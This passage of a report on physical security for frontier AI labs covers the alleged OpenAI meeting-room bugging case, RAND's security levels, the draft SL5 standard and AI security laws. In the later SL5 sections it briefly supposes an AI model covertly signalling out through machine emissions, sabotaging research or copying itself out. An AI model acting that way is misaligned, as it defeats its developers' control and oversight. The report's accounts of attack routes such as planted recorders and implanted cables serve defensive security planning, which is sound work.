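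Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to use it. No camera covered the inside at the time, so there is no footage of anyone planting the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed him near the room in September. Kikar HaShabbat reports eight occasions, while The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports nearly a dozen.

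After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it allegedly filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room. They found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder much like the first.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery and three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby on one-way tickets. OpenAI dismissed him, and says its own AI models helped it understand the recorder and identify him. It hasn't explained how, and the claim also advertises its product, so it is hard to tell what the models contributed beyond the footage and the contents of the bag.

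### The defence and the dispute over bail

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He said that Alfozan had booked the flight in advance, and that prosecutors had charged him under a law on recording, not as a foreign agent. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan's lawyers also said immigration rules prevented his wife from staying in the country beyond 12 October, and that he was about to start parental leave. Prosecutors had pointed to several electronic devices at his home, which the defence said monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

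The prosecutors' case for keeping him in jail was mostly about Saudi Arabia. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him over WhatsApp to join an AI project there. In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. They also brought up Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who had left the United States before anyone could charge him.

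On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail, troubled that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with no money of his own at stake if he fled. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Alfozan must pay half and that three friends guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, keep a curfew and stay in northern California. He also may not contact OpenAI's employees, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

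"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing. A new defence lawyer, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, although the defence plans to ask for a later date. Alfozan faces one count, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. At a hearing in November, Chhabria was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

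### What the recordings may contain

In October OpenAI said it had so far seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data, the Los Angeles Times reports. That is reassuring about the company's most valuable files, but the list doesn't include conversations. A recorder in a meeting room picks up speech, not files, and a rival could learn a research method from a short conversation.

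OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but the device may still have recorded something. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had encrypted the card, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, which covers their request to keep him in jail. Whether the device recorded anything may not matter much for the charge, which also covers trying to use such a device.

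At the November bail hearing, prosecutors said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. One prosecutor, Nick Parker, also said there was trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, spied or acted for a foreign government. Both statements can be accurate if the evidence was new, or if the government means that he possessed secret material but can't show that he stole it. No court has yet tested either claim.

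Infobae reports that the OpenAI recordings come from September. The recorder behind the television was there from about the 28th until the 30th, a short time to capture dozens of meetings in one room. Some of the recordings may therefore come from another recorder, or from a phone or laptop in meetings that Alfozan attended. Prosecutors say that his phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. They also cite notes suggesting that he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company.

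The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. A better lock on the executive room might have protected the meetings in that room, but it would not have protected meetings elsewhere or any meeting he had been invited to. For those, a company can only ban recording and, in the most sensitive meetings, have everyone leave phones and laptops outside.

### A booking rule and a lock

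The outer doors could not have stopped Alfozan because he was allowed through them, like a Google engineer whose own badge opens the server floor. The door to the executive room was the first barrier that could have distinguished him from the people allowed inside that room.

OpenAI limited who could book that room, but a booking rule doesn't keep anyone out when the room is empty. If prosecutors are right about 5 October, Alfozan could still walk in after OpenAI had found the recorder, though by then the company may have wanted whoever planted it to come back. Press accounts of the complaint don't explain how he got through the door on any occasion, or whether it had a reader.

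A company could connect the two systems, so that the door opens only for the people invited to the current meeting and for a few others such as cleaners and technicians. The reader would work roughly like this:

1. An assistant books the room from ten to eleven and enters the names of those attending.
2. The calendar sends these names to the access-control system, which adds them to the door's permission list from five to ten until eleven.
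3. Each person presents a credential on arrival, and the log records it.
4. When the meeting ends, the permissions expire and the door locks.

The log is then much more useful than a building entrance log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the room records 50 entries a day and three fall outside any meeting. Somebody can look into three entries a day. Most will be by cleaners or people who forgot a charger, and an engineer with no meeting there would stand out.

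Tailgating weakens this control, as it does any other, and some guests arrive who aren't on the list. If executives find the lock annoying, they will have someone wedge the door open, and the company will again have to rely on the booking rule. A lock also can't stop an invited person from leaving something behind, though it does reduce the number of suspects.

Room calendars deserve some protection too. Prosecutors say that Alfozan learned from a tool at work where and when executives and partners met. Questions like his are hard to pick out because new employees often ask where meeting rooms are. A company could instead stop such tools from showing the calendars of its most sensitive rooms to people who can't book them. This would apply the idea of the closed project to where and when people meet, as well as to what they discuss.

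The same approach would suit visitors who need to see confidential work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for "a secure, on-site environment". If that means a particular room, the assessors need a credential that opens it and little else, and employees not involved in the assessments don't need access to it.

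### Cameras outside and inside the room

The corridor cameras recorded Alfozan but seem to have alerted nobody before the discovery, and it would be unfair to expect otherwise. Eight to twelve sightings over September's 21 working days come to one every two or three days, which would be normal for someone who worked on that floor or walked past to get coffee. The footage became useful only once investigators knew which room to ask about and roughly when someone had planted the recorder.

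A camera inside the room would have been more direct, and OpenAI began using one there after the discovery. It may have had a good reason not to do so earlier. A camera in an executive meeting room films screens, whiteboards and faces, and if it has a microphone, a hacker who breaks into it can listen to meetings. The guards who watch the video would also see material from projects they have not been given access to.

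One compromise is a camera without a microphone that points at the door and the area around the television, and records only when the room is not booked. A person is most likely to plant a device then, and there is nothing confidential to film if staff have wiped the whiteboard. The camera would miss someone who left a device during a meeting, but the company would have a list of everyone who attended.

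The filmed visit of 5 October and the bag are probably the strongest public evidence against Alfozan, but the visit doesn't show that he planted anything a week earlier. Pernik said the defence would examine the government's evidence to find out what happened and who was responsible.

### How often to search

RAND's proposal that staff sweep the premises for unauthorised devices fits this case well. Thick walls can stop people next door from overhearing a conversation, but they don't prevent a recorder in the same room from capturing it. Searching bags at the entrance is not a good substitute, since guards in the GAO's tests often missed objects much larger than a thumb-sized recorder.

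Specialists can search a room with instruments that detect radio signals, but a recorder that saves to a card may not transmit during the search. Somebody therefore also has to check behind screens, under the table and at every socket and port, ideally using photographs of how the room should look. Google removes or disables ports that its servers don't need. Doing the same to a meeting-room television would remove a convenient power supply for a recorder.

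OpenAI found the recorder after about two days. The public accounts don't explain whether its staff were on a routine search, following up a suspicion or just fixing the television. The difference is important, because two days is fast. If a company searches each room on random days, with a chance $q$ of a search on any given day, and each search finds a device with probability $p$, the chance of finding it within $n$ days is

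$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

Suppose searches happen once a week on average, so $q$ is 1/7, and each finds 80 per cent of devices. The chance of finding a recorder is then about 22 per cent within two days and about 45 per cent within five. Daily searches would raise the two-day chance to 96 per cent. OpenAI therefore either searched this room often, had some reason to look, or was lucky.

The quick discovery also doesn't prove that the searches work in general, because nobody counts the recorders a search misses. If there were other recorders in September, as the prosecutors' photographs and recordings may indicate, someone could have carried at least one in and out unnoticed.

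Random search times matter when the suspect may be an employee. An insider who knows that the search is every Monday morning can plant a recorder that afternoon and remove it on Sunday, so even a thorough search would never find it. Equally frequent random searches would find it within those six days about half the time.

For the most important meetings, it is better to search the room just before they start. A device has to be in the room during the conversation to record it, so a search that ends as the participants arrive gives that meeting the full 80 per cent protection, provided that nobody gets in between. At 15 minutes a search, doing this for ten rooms with six meetings each would take 15 hours a day, compared with two and a half hours for searching each room once every morning. If the most sensitive meetings were kept to two rooms, searching before every one of them would take three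 hours a day.

Fitting locks and cameras to fewer rooms also costs less, but everyone in the building soon knows which two rooms are worth planting listening devices in.

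## RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

How much protection a room needs depends on who is trying to get in. OpenAI's fingerprint readers and offline computers may be enough to stop a nosy visitor but far too little to stop a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 RAND published a scale based on this idea, from SL1 for systems that can keep out amateurs to SL5 for systems that might withstand the most capable states. In March 2026 an industry group published a first draft of rules for SL5, which treats the building as the foundation for all the other protections.

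### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights. Seven are physical: walking up to a machine, planting a device, accessing a company laptop elsewhere, defeating electronic locks and cameras, opening protected hardware, breaking in with weapons, and using military force. Five more work through people, and most of the others are digital. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, though for a few the only evidence is the word of several experts.

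The experts then estimated how likely a single operation using each route would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and scored each class from 1 to 5 on every route. Each score represents a range of probabilities, and the ranges for the routes that work through people are as follows.

| Route | Amateurs and opportunists | Criminal groups and insiders | State services, ordinary operations | Top states, priority operations |
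|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the company, for example as an investor | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting access with its leaders' approval | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

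These are rounded summaries of opinion, and the experts agreed less about strong attackers than about weak ones.

RAND generally puts a measure at the lowest level whose attackers score more than 1 on the route it blocks. By that rule, defences against bribery start at SL3 and defences against planted candidates at SL4. But a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one success ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). A company that attracts many weak attackers may therefore want some measures from the next level up.

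### What each level asks of the doors

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything in the rows above it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights mostly in cloud data centres that have guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only; a log of visitors; cameras, alarms, guards and badge readers at offices |
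| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines; searches for intruders (hourly, for example) and for planted devices (monthly); staged break-ins |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | Guards and electronic systems on every route; a record of every entry; no phones or laptops near the machines |
| SL5 | Priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the machines; rigorous inspections of equipment (weekly, for example) |

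SL2 requires companies to keep weights off laptops, so a thief can no longer get them by stealing a laptop from a car or hotel room. RAND didn't design SL2 to withstand insiders, and warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 covers insiders. At this level, RAND also wants the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to protect the data centre. The hourly search should find someone who hid in the building until the staff went home. Searches for devices are monthly, so even if they never miss one, a recorder planted on a random day stays in place for about 15 days on average, compared with the roughly two days OpenAI needed in September.

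SL3 also limits how many people can access the weights. RAND suggests that at most 50 people should be able to work with them directly, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. The direct work would happen on computers with no outside connection, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device. Somebody has to search people at the door to enforce that rule, and guards searched people badly in the GAO's tests.

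At SL4, even two people acting together must not be able to reach the machines without further approval. The developer's machines must also have at least a separate room, so a locked cage in a shared hall does not qualify. The ban on devices makes it harder to photograph a screen or plant something. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, with a hidden chip that can give an outsider remote control of a computer. It looks like any other cable, which is why SL5 inspections include checks for replaced cables and drill holes.

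RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it is expected to hold when all the others have failed, so eight doors that rely on one permission list count as far fewer than eight layers.

The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. Such attacks rarely become public, so neither side has much evidence. The sceptics are surely right about the most extreme cases. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND intends the levels as a way to compare security measures with their likely results, not as a standard that a company can pass.

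### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Research methods and model weights need different protection, because a limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights but not of methods. At SL5, RAND would let at most 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to copy out. A method written in 50 kilobytes of code would use a millionth of one month's allowance, and an engineer who remembers it could take it out without using the network.

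Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic insights and listed 44 ways to obtain them. The insight levels add measures to those for weights, and a company can choose a level for each separately. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

Experts consulted for this later study rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible even for amateurs. In 2024, the experts had given amateurs at most a 20 per cent chance of bribing someone. The two results are compatible because a researcher may give away an insight without a bribe, in a conference talk or over a drink, where door controls offer no protection.

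Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know everything. Suppose a training method has four parts and 200 people know all of them. If the company splits these people into four groups that each know one part, a single leaker gives away a quarter of the method, and a rival needs a source in every group to get the rest. Doors help because each group can have its own room and permission list. The division also hinders research, because an engineer in one group may never hear that another group has already solved her problem.

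The first two insight levels are ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds measures including formal data classification and a programme against insider threats. Measures at levels 4 and 5 include isolated, shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent measures for weights, since a company can lock up a file without restricting what everyone talks about. They don't try to decide whether protecting a particular secret justifies the disruption.

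### An attacker with a billion dollars

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and use access that a state has built up over decades. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though those named don't necessarily endorse every rule.

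The main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its models in-house than from selling access to them. In 2024 RAND assumed that most models had to be online for customers, which made them very hard to isolate. A model used mainly by its own developer can be isolated at a lower cost.

The draft divides buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every computer with a network path to the protected models or research, and every desk from which people use that network, must be in a Red Zone. An office in San Francisco could contain a Red Zone with an encrypted link to a data centre elsewhere. Inside the Red Zones, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the weights. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no connection to the Red Zone network.

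### Walls, sound and radio

Red Zones follow a subset of ICD 705, the US rules for classified rooms. Companies need to follow fewer of these rules to guard against theft of weights and keys than to guard against sabotage and theft of methods. Soundproofing, for instance, presumably matters less in a server hall than in a room where researchers talk.

The simplest way to defeat a strong door is to go around it, so the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps where ducts, pipes and cables pass through. An ordinary office partition may stop at the false ceiling, where an intruder could climb over it, so even a good reader on its door would protect very little.

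People can eavesdrop without entering the facility, so the draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Any that remain must be shielded and impossible to open. People outside can see screens through a window, and its glass vibrates when people inside speak. According to RAND, the Soviet Union had equipment in 1947 that could pick up conversations from as far as 1,600 feet away. The walls must also meet one of the two highest sound ratings in the ICD 705 specifications. At the lower of these, someone outside may hear loud speech faintly but can't understand it.

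Keys can also leak through a computer's radio signals or power supply. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. Thiergart and colleagues propose radio shielding around the whole zone, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. Machines that process protected weights also go into shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The racks protect against a receiver smuggled into the room, which the outer wall can't do. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with the outside. Weight-enclave cables that leave the zone run through hardened or alarmed conduits so that nobody can tap them unnoticed.

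To counter tailgating and the use of borrowed badges, the draft requires a vestibule at every entry and exit point, with at least two authentication factors and sensors that detect a second person. Requiring vestibules at exits will cause trouble in the United States, because the 2027 building code allows them on the exit routes of business premises only for small spaces. A larger Red Zone would need either other emergency exits with alarms and guards, or special permission from local officials.

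### What an intruder can do in five minutes

Sensors cover every entrance to a Red Zone, and motion detectors cover the inside. The allowed response time is 15 minutes if staff lock all the material in approved safes before they leave, and 5 minutes if anything stays out. Staff can't lock a rack of running computers in a safe, so a data hall would presumably need the shorter time.

Whether five minutes is enough depends on when the alarm sounds. In the Unified Facilities Criteria's worked example, guards who need five minutes to respond arrive too late if the first alarm sounds only when the inner door gives way, but have a minute to spare if a sensor detects the first blow to that door, about three minutes earlier. A company that builds a Red Zone should therefore want sensors that detect an attack on the door or wall itself.

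Even if guards respond on time, an intruder may already have copied some of the weights. Over a link of ten gigabits a second, an intruder could copy 375 gigabytes in five minutes, more than a third of a one-terabyte model, and the whole model in 15 minutes. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". The guards therefore depend on other measures, such as encryption and disabled ports, to prevent copying at that speed.

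### Two people at all hours

Guards can't respond in time to someone who plants a device in seconds, or to an insider who sets off no alarm. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two-person integrity in Red Zones at all times.

This takes a lot of staff. A week has 168 hours, so one post that somebody fills around the clock needs 4.2 people who each work 40 hours:

$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2 \qquad\qquad 2 \times 4.2 = 8.4$$

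Two-person integrity doubles the number to 8.4 people, not counting leave. If each employee is away six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the company needs about 9.5 people for one zone and more than 28 for three.

The cost falls sharply if a zone may stand empty. The draft seems to allow this, because its 15-minute response time applies to rooms that staff have locked and left. If a server hall needs a pair of technicians for only 20 hours a week, they work 40 hours between them, the equivalent of one full-time job. Companies therefore have a good reason to automate routine work in the hall.

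In theory, a pair is much harder to corrupt than one person. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, and the members of a pair are independent, both would steal in one case in a million. A state intelligence service can break that independence by recruiting both people or by having one recruit the other. NIST, whose security controls the draft adapts, suggests rotating the people who must approve an action together, so that regular partners don't get the chance to conspire.

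Rotation has a drawback when two custodians are already conspiring. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, including the two conspirators, and picks a pair at random for each eight-hour shift. There are 190 possible pairs, so the two will serve together about once in 190 shifts, or roughly every two months. With fixed partners, there is only a 1 in 19 chance that the company pairs them, but if it does, they are together on every shift they work. RAND's rule for SL4 protects better against this because it requires further approval even for a pair.

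Everyone below the highest vetting tier, including repair crews, needs a continuous escort from that tier, and the company logs what they do. These measures guard against attackers like the false janitors at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank. A three-hour repair visit with two escorts takes six hours of the escorts' time.

Read literally, the escort rule also affects researchers. Anyone who uses the SL5 network has to sit in a Red Zone, but only the highest tier may be there without an escort, and Thiergart and colleagues describe that tier as custodians of the weights. A company with 200 researchers on the network would have to vet them all to the highest tier or escort them. Escorting them would take 20 custodians during working hours if each could watch ten people. Vetting them all would fit poorly with the advice of experts who told RAND that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights,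 although permission to enter a room needn't include permission to open the files.

### Vetting without a government

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians. People at every level fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the form for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND had called for more frequent screening at SL3, with extensive checks every six months for people with access to the weights, but the draft also has the company monitor custodians intensively between screenings.

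From the third security level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth they must also announce their travel. Even if Linwei Ding had lied under such rules, Google would have had more records to compare with his badge scans and a clear breach to act on.

A private employer can't search intelligence files, so it may not recognise a candidate whom a foreign state has trained. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the attacker they assume. They rely partly on dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an operation on the weights. They also suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

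Government vetting isn't a complete answer either. It didn't stop Ana Montes from spying for Cuba or Robert Hanssen from spying for Moscow within the FBI. The questionnaires can also become a target. According to RAND, the hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management reached tens of millions of SF-86 records. A company that collects such forms should protect them nearly as well as the weights, because they describe employees' debts, relatives and weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service would find useful for recruiting those employees.

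### Why build before the need is clear

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In six months a company can rewrite its rules and perhaps hire the guards, but it can't design and build a shielded data centre. The first draft therefore mostly covers what takes longest to put in place: buildings, hardware and the organisation for vetting people.

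Secure chips also take a long time to obtain, because their makers have to build security features into the design before production starts. Customers who ask later have to wait for another generation. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that commercial products generally aren't guaranteed to resist physical attack. Until chips can protect themselves from someone with instruments in the room, they will depend on the room's physical security.

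The argument for building early is that it keeps an option open. If shielding cost $20 million in a new hall and $100 million in an existing one, including the months when the hall stands idle (both figures are invented), building it at once would be cheaper on average if the company put the chance of needing it above 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm from a theft during the delay, which is another reason to build early. It also leaves out a reason to wait, which is that the company could build the wrong thing because the task force hasn't yet settled some basic requirements.

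A sensible compromise is to build the walls, the shielding and the space for vestibules, and to leave the strictest daily rules until the company needs them. Unused shielding doesn't slow anyone down, whereas inside a weight enclave researchers may not write and run code interactively, and every program must first be tested and signed. They can still experiment quickly elsewhere on the SL5 network, but research that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying how a model works internally, would suffer most. RAND's experts disagreed more about measures that hinder research in ways like these than about any others at SL4 and SL5.

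### Theft through the network

Thieves who can't get past the doors may break in through the network, which even heavy spending on Red Zones may not prevent. The draft cuts the SL5 network off from all outside networks, but in practice such isolation tends to have gaps. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind had unintended connections about 300 times a year.

USB drives are the usual way to carry malicious software into an isolated network. The security company ESET counted 17 toolkits for such attacks over 15 years, and all of them used USB devices. Somebody has to carry the drive in, knowingly or not, so a search at the door or a ban on devices can keep it out.

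Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that stealing the weights would take a long time even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. This makes it hard to train one model across distant sites, and the proposed workarounds, such as exchanging updates by courier once a day, are speculative. Guards would also have to let authorised drives out while stopping unauthorised ones that may look the same.

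The most serious gap is outside the Red Zone. The draft's isolated network is for developing, training and using models internally. A company that also sells access to the same model needs copies in internet-connected data centres, and an attacker will target those copies instead. RAND proposed sealed hardware that could run a model but never release its weights, though in 2024 it knew of no existing version. A developer that wants SL5 for its most capable model would need something like this hardware, or would have to restrict the model to internal use.

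### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list their own doubts, several of them about the building. They haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could change the cost greatly. They also ask whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. On long-distance links, they doubt that even two encryption devices from different suppliers would keep out a state, so they fall back on drives.

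Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves a Red Zone, whereas a government agency would approve a room for classified material. This raises the question of whether a company can certify itself, since the person approving the zone works for a company that wants the building in use as soon as possible. An outside inspector would be more independent, although the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had federal inspectors and kept high ratings until the 2012 break-in.

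Version 0.1 also has no measures designed specifically for AI systems that act against their developer. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. Many of the draft's existing measures would help, including isolation and shielding, but vestibules don't restrain a model, and two-person integrity does so only if the two people can tell what it is doing.

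### How far developers have got

In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Many of its experts thought companies already had many of the measures in the report, especially those at the lower levels. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that, for insights, most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures and could probably begin work on level 3 straight away. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that it didn't consider any developer to be at SL5 in March 2026.

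None of these estimates assigns a level to a named company, and outsiders can compare only a few published measures with the scale. Google describes several checkpoints with badges and iris scans between the street and its servers, which, as described, would satisfy SL3's requirement for two barriers. Its 2024 security overview doesn't mention a rule against being alone with the machines, which SL5 would require. Even a complete list of doors and guards couldn't establish a company's level, because each level also covers software, suppliers and staff, so a developer with SL5 rooms and SL2 software is at SL2.

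## Laws, certificates and audits

RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard are voluntary. The binding rules are laws on the security of AI models that the European Union, three American states and the US Congress have adopted since 2024. Most of these laws are short, few mention buildings, and none specifies a lock, a reader or a guard. Customers and governments therefore also rely on general security certificates, whose auditors check door records at many companies, including those outside AI.

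| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Restricted entry, site inspections, background checks, staged attacks | As above | None of its own |
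| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon | Follow a security framework that the Pentagon has to write | Enacted December 2025 | None named |
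| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | September 2026 | None |

### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations carries this risk. Recital 115, in the act's preamble, lists physical access controls among the ways to protect weights, algorithms and servers. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create legal duties.

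"Adequate" is a loose standard. The US rules for classified rooms limit how often an entry system may admit the wrong person, but European developers have no such limit to meet. One company could call a badge reader adequate, and another a vestibule with two guards.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, is more specific. A company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and choose its protection accordingly. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include the following:

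- The company keeps a register of every device and location where it stores the weights.
- Only people who need to be there may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the company regularly inspects those places for unauthorised people or devices.
- Employees and contractors who could obtain access to the weights undergo background checks.
- The company tests its physical and network access controls with frequent staged attacks, and periodically tests the integrity of its staff.

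The inspections resemble the searches RAND proposes, but the code sets no frequency beyond "regularly". A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It needs an outside security review only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the company initially makes that judgement itself.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Locking up the exempt model's weights would protect little, because a thief could download a better model for free. The research methods behind the exempt model might still be worth stealing, but the code's detailed measures are mostly about weights.

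Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must have given the office a report on its security measures and how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The company may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it. It must also supply any outside security reviews that confidentiality allows it to share. The office can therefore learn far more than the public about a developer's physical security.

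The office may not have enough staff to read these reports critically. The experts who led the drafting recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the act's computing threshold within a few years.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

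The Commission didn't name the recipients at the time. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She spoke after AI systems had attacked other companies during tests, so the Commission may have been more interested in how developers contain their models than in how they guard their buildings.

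A company must answer such a request and risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. That power concerns technical access to a model, so it does not clearly include a right to enter a data centre and test its doors.

### The American states

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that includes the "cybersecurity practices" they use to protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The law doesn't mention doors, but a developer that takes insider threats seriously will almost certainly need to cover them.

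California also requires the company to follow its own framework. A company that promises hourly searches of its data hall breaks the law the first time it misses one, but a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only "appropriate physical security". The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to write vaguely. The company may also redact whatever would endanger its security or trade secrets, as long as it describes the kind of information removed and the reason, and keeps the full text for five years.

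A developer whose model weights are stolen must tell the state only if the theft results in death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and quietly uses them for research, the developer may never have to report it. The European code is stricter. Its signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

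Employees provide another check. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law to the state's attorney general. This probably covers a security engineer who protects the weights and reports that the company has stopped doing the searches it promised, but probably not a contract guard, since the law refers to employees of the developer.

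In July 2026 Illinois adopted much the same rules and added an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same template but does not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

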